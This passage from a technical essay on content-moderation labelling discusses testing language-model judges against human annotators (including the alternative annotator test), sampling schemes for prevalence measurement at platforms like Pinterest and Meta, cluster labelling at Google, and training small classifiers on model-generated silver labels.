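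The usual remedy is to split the gold items before tuning begins, using one part to improve the prompt and keeping the other for a final test. If the team keeps changing the prompt based on the final test results, that part becomes tuning data too. Splitting has a drawback when violations are rare, because each part then contains few of them.

Tian and colleagues use the golden set as a fixed test while developing prompts and don't mention holding any of it out, so their scores for tuned prompts may be somewhat too high. The prevalence system does get fresh test items, because Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

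### The argument for replacing human labellers

The savings can be large. When Pinterest stopped using the majority vote of three reviewers to measure prevalence and used a language model instead, its labelling costs fell more than 30-fold. The argument that such a switch also preserves quality has three premises:

1. The model's labels agree closely with people's labels.
2. Close agreement means that the model measures the same thing as the people do.
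3. The items in the test resemble those the model will label in use.

Nakamura and colleagues recently found close agreement between language models and students. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral-7B, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven tasks, the students' average alpha was only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

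A model that matches these students may not match experts. The students had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, and the researchers expect that a trained team would agree more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which models agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of judgements, with a median of 83%. The result can depend heavily on the choice of human reference. In one of these studies, a model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

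Average agreement can be high even when agreement on particular questions is poor. In the psychosis study, the vote's kappa with the human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion, and was lowest for whether the chatbot had embellished. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* compared models' ratings of risk of bias in clinical trials with human ratings in five domains. Kappa was between about 0.64 and 0.71 in three domains, but 0.27 to 0.31 in another.

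Pooling the answers to several questions can raise kappa above its average for the separate questions. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports this for human annotators. Their kappa was 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevance, clarity of structure and keeping to the scope, but 0.54 for the pooled answers. If annotators tend to give high scores on the same questions and low scores on the others, pooled kappa counts this shared pattern as agreement.

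### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a model agrees with people closely enough to replace one, which a single kappa can't establish. The test gives a yes-or-no answer and doesn't need gold labels. It checks whether the model matches a group of annotators about as well as each member of the group matches the others.

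1. At least three people and the model label the same random sample, typically of 50 to 100 items.
2. The team leaves out one annotator. For each item, it calculates what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the left-out annotator.
3. The model scores a point if its share is at least as high as the annotator's, and the annotator scores a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's. Both score on a tie. Their average scores are *ρ*ᶠ for the model and *ρ*ʰ for the annotator.
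4. The team tests whether *ρ*ᶠ is greater than *ρ*ʰ − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The team repeats steps 2 to 4 for every annotator and adjusts the results for the number of tests. If the model beats at least half of the annotators, it passes.

The test in step 4 uses the difference *d* on each item, which is the annotator's point minus the model's. With *d̄* as the average difference, *s* as its standard deviation across items and *n* as the number of items, the statistic is

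*t* = (*d̄* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*).

A strongly negative *t* counts as a win for the model. The adjustment in step 5, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%.

Suppose a model and an expert tie on 80 of 100 items, the model does better on 8 and the expert on 12. Then *ρ*ᶠ is 0.88, *ρ*ʰ is 0.92 and *d̄* is 0.04. The standard deviation is 0.45, so with ε at 0.2 the statistic is −3.6 and the model wins easily, although the expert was closer to the other experts more often. With ε at 0.1 the statistic is −1.3 and the model does not win. The outcome depends on ε, which reflects how much accuracy the team will give up for lower cost.

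Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets and six models: two versions each of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, plus Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Two datasets used images, which only the Gemini and GPT models could process. The table shows the results for prompts without worked examples.

| Dataset and task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| WAX: how two words are related | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
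| CEBaB-A: opinions in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S: star ratings of the same kind of review | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| KiloGram: describing abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| Framing: how articles present climate change | 4 skilled annotators | 5 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 skilled annotators | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion: features of skin lesions | 6 skilled annotators | 2 of 4 |
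| LGBTeen: emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench: comparing chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval: quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

Models passed 25 of these 56 tests. They passed only 2 of 18 against experts, even with the larger allowance. However, the tasks in the two groups of tests were also different. Results varied within datasets too. On skin lesions, every model passed on colour features but struggled with shape, such as whether a border was irregular.

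Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped nearly every model, and two then passed the test on SummEval. Asking a model to reason step by step lowered performance in 45% of cases, and combining models did no better than adding worked examples. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how the test behaves than of what current models can do.

A model that passes is about as useful as one more annotator of the same kind, but it may not match gold labels that experts have discussed and adjudicated. A model that reproduced the annotators' majority vote on every item would get the best possible score, even if the majority was sometimes wrong.

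The test also depends on how good the annotators are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) warns that it becomes unreliable when they rarely agree. Calderon and colleagues expect low agreement to make the test harder for a model to pass, because the results vary more. But the allowance can make it easier to pass. Suppose three annotators answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, and a program does the same. The average difference between the program and any annotator is then zero, with a standard error of 0.05. An allowance of 0.2 is four times the standard error, so the program would usually pass.

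The result was less extreme in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), where Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and three experts judged whether answers stated particular claims. With ε at 0.2, the model won against all three experts. Its average kappa with them was 0.59, compared with 0.48 among the experts themselves. Before the study, the researchers had decided not to call any model adequate unless the experts' alpha reached 0.80 on one kind of label and 0.667 on another. It reached only 0.53 and 0.49, and the researchers described the model's result as alignment with a noisy panel. *LEXam* (2025) used a stricter version of the test on answers to law exams, with ε at zero, and a group of models still won against all three legal experts on 50 items.

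A program that never flags anything can also pass the test when violations are rare. In the invented platform's high-traffic tier, where 0.5% of items break the policy, a random sample of 100 items has a 61% chance of containing no violation. On such a sample, the program would match careful experts on almost every item. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for uneven classes and suggest requiring more than half of the wins when the stakes are high.

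### Shortcuts and shared errors

As with human reviewers, close agreement doesn't show that a model's labels measure what the policy describes. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) argues that a model can agree with people by using a shortcut, such as a word that often appears in violations, without applying the definition.

People and models may also rely on the same misleading cue. Pita cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged from transcripts of speed dates how attracted the participants were to each other. The model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the couples had exchanged contact details. Both the model and the people took negative words as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

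Shortcuts can do more harm when they affect groups differently. In another study that Pita describes, four models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes. For ten of the codes, the best model's errors depended on who was speaking. A researcher using those labels could have reported differences between the groups that didn't exist in the interviews. A small classifier trained on human labels had this problem with only one code, so the task wasn't the cause.

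Changing the prompt can also change what a model measures. When researchers asked GPT-4 about each moral theme separately, it found only 15% of the comments that people had labelled "authority". When they listed all the themes together, it applied that label to far too many comments, and only 13% to 19% of those labels were correct. Labels for care, the theme that models handled best, stayed stable.

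Most of the models in these studies are several years old, so newer ones may make fewer such errors. But higher agreement alone wouldn't show that a model had stopped using shortcuts. Nakamura and colleagues offer some evidence that models and people respond to the same features of a text. On the tasks where the students agreed most, models matched a left-out student 89% of the time if the other two students agreed, and 66% if they disagreed. This makes it less likely that the models' errors are entirely their own, but doesn't rule out a shortcut that the students also used.

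Experts can check for shared errors by judging labels without knowing who made them. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), five models and three trained people applied 72 codes, and an expert reviewed the labels this way. For some codes, the people agreed on an interpretation, but the expert rejected it and preferred the models'. For others, people and models agreed moderately well, but the expert often rejected the labels from both.

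Pita suggests splitting a definition into parts. The model answers a question about each part and quotes the text that supports its answer. A fixed rule then combines the answers. For a policy on threats, a team could ask whether the post names a target, whether it expresses an intention to cause harm, and whether it quotes someone else. Reviewers can then see which part went wrong. Splitting the definition won't help if the policy is wrong, or if its parts don't cover what the team wants to find.

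### Pinterest's comparison of labellers

Test items may also differ from the items a model will label in practice. Tian and colleagues compared several labellers on Pinterest's golden set for adult content. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points above or below a single non-expert reviewer. The "balanced" and "low false positive" prompts came from separate rounds of tuning.

| Labeller | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
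|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +4.0 | −2.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o, balanced | +6.6 | +18.9 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced | +9.0 | +20.0 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced | +22.5 | +47.7 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, low false positive | +19.5 | +43.5 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5, balanced | +13.5 | +16.5 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5, low false positive | −10.3 | −0.5 | −6.8 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the models were on a par with a single non-expert reviewer. This is fair for F1 but not for false positives. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had an F1 half a point below the reviewer's, but GPT-4.1's false positive rate was 20 points higher than the reviewer's and Gemini's was almost 48 points higher.

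The differences are consistent with a golden set in which about 58% of items are violations, and a reviewer who finds 75% of the violations and wrongly flags 13% of the harmless items. In that case, GPT-4.1 would find 84% of the violations and wrongly flag 33% of the harmless items. For every 100 items, it would find about five more violations than the reviewer and raise about eight more false alarms, which nearly cancel out in F1.

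They would not cancel out where violations are rare. In the invented high-traffic tier, with 50 violations among 10,000 items, the same rates would mean four or five more violations found and about 2,000 more false alarms.

GPT-5's results depended heavily on the prompt. Switching from one prompt to the other lowered its false positive rate by 17 points, but also lowered its recall by almost 24 points. The same kind of tuning barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. A single score for GPT-5 therefore describes the model and prompt together, and a team with different priorities could reasonably choose the prompt with the lower F1.

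False positive rates this high would be unacceptable in production, but they are probably due largely to the borderline items in the golden set. Suppose a model wrongly flags 40% of borderline harmless items and 0.1% of obviously harmless ones. If 80% of the harmless items in a golden set are borderline, the model's false positive rate there is 32%. If only 1% are borderline in production, the rate falls to 0.5%, even though the model is just as accurate on each kind of item.

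Recall may be higher in production than on the golden set if most violations are obvious, or lower if people post new kinds of violation that the set doesn't include. To measure either rate for production, a team needs human labels for a random sample of production items. Dobi and colleagues recommend drawing these items from the sample that Pinterest uses to estimate prevalence, and they can then correct that estimate for labelling errors.

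The Bluesky study had a more realistic set of harmless posts, which Chou and colleagues drew at random from posts without a moderation label. Their results still don't show what precision a platform would get. For rudeness, they tested the models on 520 posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled rude and 786 without a label, so about 40% carried the label. In their original sample of 4.3 million posts, only 26 posts carried it. The models found 95% to 98% of the posts that all the human labellers considered rude, and wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of those that none did. Even 4% of 4.3 million is more than 170,000 posts. The moderators had probably missed many rude posts, but the false alarms could still far outnumber the rude posts. On intolerance and threats, the models wrongly flagged no more than about 2% but missed many more violations than they did on rudeness.

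### Newer models at Pinterest

Dobi and colleagues tested later models on golden sets for two other policy areas, which they call A and B. The differences are again in percentage points relative to a single reviewer. FPR is the false positive rate.

| Labeller | Recall, A | FPR, A | F1, A | Recall, B | FPR, B | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 | −1.3 | +2.7 |
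| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 | −7.5 | −0.6 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, full policy text | +2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 | +8.2 | +3.7 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 | −4.1 | +2.1 | −4.1 |
| Majority of three model answers | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

The models' false positive rates are much closer to the reviewer's here than in the adult-content comparison. Better models may explain some of this, but the policies, golden sets and prompts also differed. The engineers had tuned the prompts for area A to reduce false positives, which probably explains some of the missed violations there.

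Dobi and colleagues argue that a vote among models can both raise recall and lower the false positive rate. In area A, the vote had a false positive rate as low as those of Claude Opus 4.6 and the high-reasoning version of GPT-5.4, and it found more violations than either. Its false positive rate was 6 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its recall was 9 points lower. In area B, Gemini alone had a higher F1 than the vote. Voting made the result depend less on the choice of model, as it did in the psychosis study, but it did not match the F1 of a majority of three people in either area.

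The ranking of models also changed with the policy. Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points below the reviewer's in area A but only 4 points below in area B. The table has no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Pinterest requires a new test on a golden set whenever it changes a model, and these results suggest it needs one for each policy too.

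## Which items get the expensive labels

A language model that has passed its tests on gold labels may still be too slow or expensive to run on every item, so teams have to choose which items it labels and which of those a person also checks. They usually start with the items that get the most views.

Facebook (2019) explained its method of measuring violations by noting that online content does harm by being seen, and that the number of views varies enormously. A post may reach a huge audience quickly or stay online for years without a single reader. The company compared its approach to measuring air quality, where regulators want to know the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe.

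View counts can guide labelling for two aims. A team that wants to reduce the harm users see has to find violating items, especially those that will get many more views. A team that wants to measure how much harm there is needs labels that represent all the items, including the many that hardly anyone opens. When the number of labels is fixed, using more of them for one aim leaves fewer for the other.

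### Counting items and counting views

Let *Y*ⱼ be 1 if item *j* breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, let *C*ⱼ be its number of views, and let *N* be the number of items. Then

item prevalence = Σ *Y*ⱼ / *N*

exposure-weighted prevalence = Σ *C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ.

Item prevalence counts every post once, while exposure-weighted prevalence counts a post once for each view. The two measures give very different results for the invented platform.

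| | Items | Violating items | Share of all views | Violating views, as a share of all views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-traffic tier | 10,000 | 50 | 80% | 0.4% |
| Remainder | 990,000 | 19,800 | 20% | 0.4% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 19,850 | 100% | 0.8% |

Item prevalence is 1.985%. The exposure-weighted prevalence of 0.8% depends on the assumption that violating items get as many views as other items in the same tier. If violating items in the remainder got only half as many views as harmless ones there, the exposure-weighted figure would fall to about 0.6%. A real platform doesn't need this assumption, because its logs record each item's views.

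Labelling the 10,000 most-viewed items covers 80% of views and half of the violating views, but only 50 of the 19,850 violating items. Covering the other half of the violating views would require labelling 99 times as many items. A label in the high-traffic tier therefore covers, on average, 99 times as many violating views as a label outside it, even though violating items are only a quarter as common in that tier.

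False alarms also do more harm on popular items. If the invented platform removed the 45 violations and 199 harmless items that its language model flags in the high-traffic tier, and viewing patterns stayed the same, the removed violations would have received 0.36% of all views and the removed harmless items about 1.6%. This is a good reason to use the most accurate labeller on popular items and to have people check its flags.

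A label can only prevent views that come after it. Facebook lists four reasons people see harmful content: the company detects it after people have seen it, people see it while it waits for review, a reviewer wrongly leaves it up, or nobody detects or reports it. Exposure-weighted prevalence includes all four, whereas a count of removed posts doesn't measure how much the company missed.

Large platforms publish exposure-weighted figures. YouTube estimates its Violative View Rate by sampling views and sending the videos to reviewers, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Adult nudity and sexual activity fell to between 0.07% and 0.08% of views, from between 0.10% and 0.11% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the drop to using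 language models to close gaps in enforcement.

These figures also depend on who labels the sample and how. On Instagram, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the sample. Meta also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence, which could change the labels again.

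### When a rarely viewed item matters as much

Exposure-weighted prevalence gives every violating view the same weight, regardless of harm. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) gives a fuller formula, in which total impact is the number of violating views multiplied by the impact of each view. The company could count views easily but could not quantify their impact, such as how much worse terrorist propaganda is than hate speech. It could only sort harms into categories and prioritize some of them.

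For some harms, a ranking by views would put the worst items near the bottom. In September 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit, reported that Meta had run more than 300 advertisements containing suspected AI-generated child sexual abuse material that year. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) gives their combined reach as more than 29,000 people, or roughly 100 per advertisement, so a cut-off based on views would probably have missed most of them.

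The harm may also fall on someone other than the viewers. Someone who announces a suicide plan to a few friends is more at risk than the friends who read it. A post that reveals where someone is hiding can be dangerous after a single view. For such harms, the number of violating items or victims is more informative than the share of views, and a platform has to search the remainder as well. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes giving priority to posts about terrorism and suicide as well as to viral violations. To decide what human reviewers see first, Meta considers how severe the harm could be, how quickly people are sharing the content, and how likely it is to break a rule.

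Exposure-weighted prevalence also doesn't measure how violating views are distributed among people. On the invented platform, 0.8% could mean that one in every 125 items each user sees breaks the policy, or that a small group sees almost nothing but violating items. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring user reach, the share of a day's active users who saw at least one violating item. This requires data on individual users, which a sample of items doesn't provide.

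### A traffic cut-off with a random sample below it

One simple approach is to label everything above a traffic cut-off and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the invented platform labels its whole high-traffic tier and a random 1,000 of the remaining items, and that every label is right. Wrong labels would need a separate correction. The sample would contain about 20 violations, giving an estimated violation rate of 2% among the remaining items, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 2.9%.

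The estimate of item prevalence has almost the same uncertainty, because 99% of all items are in the remainder. Exposure-weighted prevalence is more certain, because the remainder gets only a fifth of the views. If items in the same tier get equal views, the estimate is 0.8% plus or minus about 0.17 percentage points.

If the platform only wanted to measure prevalence, it could make better use of the same 11,000 labels by labelling a random 7,300 items in the high-traffic tier and 3,700 in the remainder. The margin of error would shrink from 0.17 to about 0.11 points for exposure-weighted prevalence, and from 0.86 to 0.45 points for item prevalence. But 2,700 high-traffic items would go unlabelled, including 13 or 14 violations that the platform could have removed. A safety team might reasonably accept less precise estimates to find those violations.

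Silver labels for popular items can't replace the random sample, because popular items don't represent the whole platform. On the invented platform, extrapolating from them would give an item prevalence of 0.5%, or 5,000 violating items instead of 19,850. These labels show only that violations in the high-traffic tier account for 0.4% of all views. Without any labels from the remainder, exposure-weighted prevalence could be anywhere between 0.4% and 20.4%, and labelling more high-traffic items wouldn't narrow this range.

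Popular items probably differ from the remainder. They have had more viewers who could report them, so moderators may have already removed many of the violations among them. The remainder may also contain more items that are recent or in languages with few speakers on the platform.

Label accuracy can also differ between groups of items. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, tested TikTok's labelling system on sexually suggestive videos in the five largest language groups. The system wrongly flagged 13.2% of harmless videos in the language group where it did worst, and 8.6% overall. If few of a platform's popular items were in that language, a test on popular items would largely miss this problem. A small classifier trained only on popular items may do worse on the rest for similar reasons.

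### Pinterest's weighted sample

A random sample from the remainder becomes inefficient when violations are very rare, because it contains few of them or none. Pinterest instead uses a method without a cut-off. Any item that someone viewed that day can enter the sample, but its chance depends on its views and on a risk score from the company's existing safety models. As Dobi and colleagues define it, the weight of item *j* is

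*w*ⱼ = *C*ⱼ^ν × (*s*ⱼ^γ + ε),

where *C*ⱼ is its number of views that day and *s*ⱼ is its risk score. The exponents ν and γ set how much views and risk matter. The small constant ε keeps items with very low scores within reach of the sample. Items without a score, such as new ones, can get the day's median score.

The probability that a single draw picks an item is its weight divided by the sum of all weights, *p*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ / Σ*w*. If both exponents are 0, every item has the same chance. If ν is 1 and γ is 0, an item's chance is proportional to its views. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production, so an item's chance is roughly proportional to its views times its risk score. An item with 9,000 views and a risk score of 0.1 then has about the same chance as one with 1,000 views and a risk score of 0.9.

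This sample contains too many risky items to represent the platform, so Pinterest corrects for the selection when it estimates prevalence:

estimated prevalence = Σ(*C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ) / Σ(*C*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ),

where both sums cover only the sampled items. With ν and γ at 1 and ε close to 0, the views cancel out, and each sampled item counts in proportion to 1 / *s*ⱼ. Suppose two items have equal views but scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The riskier one is nine times as likely to enter the sample but counts only a ninth as much. The estimate can therefore be right even if the risk scores are poor, though poor scores make it less precise.

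The software can draw the sample in a single pass through the day's items. It picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each item, divides −ln(*U*) by the item's weight *w*ⱼ, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights tend to have smaller results, so they enter the sample more often.

Over a year of daily runs, adding the risk score to sampling by views multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. The language model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in these areas. The team calculates that this is enough to detect week-to-week changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5% relative to the usual level.

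Precision improves by a smaller factor than the number of violations found. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of which were violations, and drew 10,000 items in each of 500 trials. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. A team sampling by views alone would need about 3.4 times as many labels to get an interval that narrow, since the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

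Weighting the risk score too heavily made the estimate worse. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. With this exponent, an item with a score of 0.9 is 6,561 times as likely to enter the sample as an item with a score of 0.1 and the same number of views. If the low-scoring item is sampled, it counts 6,561 times as much as the high-scoring one, so a few such items can determine the estimate.

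Pinterest checks for this with the effective sample size, (Σ*a*)² / Σ*a*², where *a* is the *C*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ of each sampled item. It equals the number of draws when all items count equally and falls as a few items dominate. At γ = 4, the 10,000 draws in the simulation had an effective sample size of only about 100. Dobi and colleagues recommend the lowest γ that produces enough violations.

They also simulated a risk model that had become worse at telling violations from harmless items. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the confidence interval became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider with severe deterioration. Precision fell because the sample contained fewer violations, while the effective sample size hardly changed. A team therefore has to track the number of violations in the sample as well as the effective sample size.

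Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement, not to act against content or users. A team that also wanted to remove the most-viewed violations would need to label every item above some number of views, because a sample can miss even a very popular item.

### Google's labels for clusters

When many items are nearly identical, a team can label one and copy the label to the rest. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) used this approach to look for sexually suggestive and similar images in advertisements, because Google could not afford to run a language model on all its image ads.

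The system first collected images that resembled ones already labelled as violations, came from accounts with past violations, or had high scores from older models. It then removed duplicates, inactive ads and images that already had labels, and chose a varied selection of the rest. The language model labelled this selection, and software copied each label to similar images. The newly labelled images helped the system find candidates for the next round.

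From 400 million images collected over 30 days, the system selected about 400,000 for the language model. It found about twice as many violations as an older model of a different kind, with higher precision. The system helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that violated this policy.

Copying labels doubled the number of ads marked as violations. If this figure and the comparison with the older model cover the same images, the language model on its own found only about as many violations as the older model, and the improvement came from copying.

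Copying labels also copies mistakes. If the language model mislabels an image that represents 5,000 near-identical ads, all 5,000 get the wrong label. The average error rate needn't rise, but errors will come in large groups, and a harmless advertiser could lose a whole campaign at once. Near-identical images may also need different labels, for example if one has an offensive caption. Qiao and colleagues got better results when they measured similarity using more than one type of data.

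The company can't use the results to estimate prevalence, because the system mainly selects images that resemble known violations or come from suspicious accounts. It may never select images that break the policy in a new way. The company would need a separate random sample to find out how often such images appear.

In Google's later expert-curation study, Krause and Chang asked experts about pairs of advertisements that the model had labelled differently, instead of copying labels between similar advertisements. According to Chen and colleagues, TikTok accepts a model's confident labels for simpler policies and sends videos with low-confidence labels to human annotators. It also checks a sample of the accepted labels.

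Machine labels have become cheaper, but a large platform would still have reason to save its most expensive ones for selected items. TikTok labels about 200,000 videos a day, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this takes its most elaborate labelling system 83.5 hours of processing on Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, 400 million videos would take about 167,000 hours. Still images would take less time, but enough to justify being selective.

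### Items that suddenly become popular

A list of popular items can go out of date within hours. Suppose a platform labels items once they reach 1,000 views, and a violating post reaches this cut-off and then doubles its views every hour. If the platform labels and removes the post within an hour, it will have had about 2,000 views. If the platform updates its list only once a night, and the next update is ten hours after the post reaches the cut-off, the post will have had over a million views by then.

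Platforms can reduce this delay by considering how fast an item is spreading as well as its total views. Meta's review systems give priority to content that is spreading quickly. Google's advertising system stores selected images that its language model has labelled. It labels near-duplicates of those images as soon as they arrive, so it can catch a re-uploaded violation before it becomes popular.

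Pinterest's method reacts more slowly because it is designed for measurement. The company draws a new sample every day using that day's views, so an item's weight rises with its views. This can bring a new kind of violation into the sample even when the risk models fail to detect it. With both exponents at 1, an item with a million views and a score of 0.05 has more weight than one with 50,000 views and a score of 0.9. If a popular violation keeps appearing in the daily samples, experts examine whether it reflects an unclear policy, a new threat or a language-model error.

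A traffic cut-off can also miss a trend made up of many items with few views. If a violating video had a thousand copies with 500 views each, every copy would fall below a cut-off of 1,000 views, but together they would have half a million. Adding up the views of similar items before applying the cut-off would catch them.

*When Rules Fall Short* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such imitations can flood TikTok within days of the original video. The company's manual process for spotting a new kind of violation and updating the policy often took several months. In one case, creators used "#teamwork" stickers to pressure viewers into liking or following them, which the written clickbait policy did not cover.

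The researchers built a system in which language models look for videos that conflict with a policy's purpose, even if no specific rule applies. The system sets aside videos that existing rules cover and clusters the rest into variants of known problems and new problems. It then drafts new rules, which people have to review because some of the videos may be harmless. In an online experiment, policies produced this way reduced views of videos with new kinds of violation by 14.9%.

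## Training a small classifier on silver labels

The invented platform has 990,000 items outside its high-traffic tier, and running a language model on all of them may cost too much. A team can instead have the model label a sample, train a small classifier on those silver labels, and run the classifier on the rest. Researchers call this distillation.

In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) estimated that labelling 6.2 million tweets on four dimensions with GPT-4 would have cost nearly $9,000. Speed can matter as much as cost. InfoQ's *Scaling Human Judgment* describes how the file-storage company Dropbox trains a separate model to rank search results, because using a language model during a search would be too slow. People label a small set of documents by how well they answer a query, and engineers use this set to calibrate a language model. The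 language model then produces hundreds of thousands or even millions of labels for training the ranking model, about 100 times what the human effort alone would yield.

### From silver labels to a trained classifier

Pangakis and Wolken's procedure has four steps.

1. The language model labels 250 texts that people have already labelled, and the researchers adjust the prompt to improve the match.
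2. The model labels 1,000 more texts with the final prompt.
3. The researchers train a small classifier on these 1,000 silver labels.
4. They test the classifier on another 1,000 texts with human labels.

The small classifier usually starts from BERT or a related language model, which has at most a few hundred million parameters and has already learned general patterns of language. For each training item, the classifier outputs a probability *p* that the label is "yes". The penalty is −log *p* if the silver label is "yes" and −log(1 − *p*) if it is "no", and training adjusts the classifier to minimize the average penalty.

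Suppose the classifier cannot distinguish between 100 training posts, and the language model flagged 70 of them. The average penalty is smallest at *p* = 0.7, so the classifier learns the chance that the language model would flag such a post. If experts would have flagged only 50 of the 100, the score would still be 0.7, because the training data contains no expert labels.

A team can also train on soft labels, the language model's probabilities for each category, instead of hard labels, which give only its final choice. *Heirloom* (2026), a method for carrying a phone's personalised model over to a newer base model, shows how to obtain soft labels. Before choosing the next token, a language model gives every possible token a score. Software rescales the scores for the first token of each label into probabilities that add up to 1. Scores of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no" become about 0.73 and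 0.27. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the small model's own.

Whether the labels are hard or soft changes what the classifier learns. If the language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 similar posts, and software stores only the more likely answer, all 100 hard labels are "yes" and the classifier learns a score close to 1. With soft labels, it learns a score of 0.6. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), a study of statistical analysis with model labels, found that the probabilities can carry information that hard labels discard. Among texts with the same hard label, a higher model probability went with a larger share of human annotators making the same judgement, at least for texts labelled as factual or as the writer's opinion. The paper recommends storing the full probabilities but warns against treating them as a true measure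 of uncertainty.

*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) points out that many teams have to use hard labels because the best language models are closed and running them throughout training is expensive. It found that mixing hard and soft labels worked better than using either alone for training models that generate text, but this result may not hold for classifiers.

### Errors that depend only on the true class

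A classifier can learn something useful from labels that are often wrong. Let η be the probability that an item with given content truly breaks the policy. Suppose the language model flags a share *r* of violations (its recall) and a share *f* of harmless items (its false positive rate), whatever else the items contain. The chance that it flags the item is then

*r*η + *f*(1 − η) = *f* + (*r* − *f*)η.

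This is a special case of a result in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016). If *r* is greater than *f*, the score rises with η, so the classifier ranks items in the same order as one trained on perfect labels.

The scores themselves span a narrower range than the true probabilities. For the invented language model, with a recall *r* of 90% and a false positive rate *f* of 2%, an item with true probability η of being a violation gets a learned score of 0.02 + 0.88η. A certain violation scores 0.90, and an item with an even chance of being a violation scores 0.46. A team that knows both rates from gold labels can recover the true probability as (score − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

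The squeezing can be much stronger. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments on news articles, with a recall of 0.65 and a false positive rate of 0.19 against gold labels. If its errors depended only on the true class, the classifier would give a certainly toxic comment a score of 0.65 and a certainly harmless one 0.19. A cut-off of 0.5 would then catch only comments with at least a 67% chance of being toxic. The comments would still be ranked in the right order, so the team could fix this by lowering the cut-off.

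The argument assumes plenty of training data and a classifier flexible enough to learn the pattern. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested what happens with a few thousand labels. They trained Laya, a 395-million-parameter classifier, on 2,818 short messages for tasks that included routing a message to the right department and rating its urgency. A language model had written and labelled the messages, and a second pass had to choose the same label independently. Khan and Misri deliberately changed some of the training labels and tested the classifier on 1,065 new messages from the same source.

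| Training labels changed | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points |
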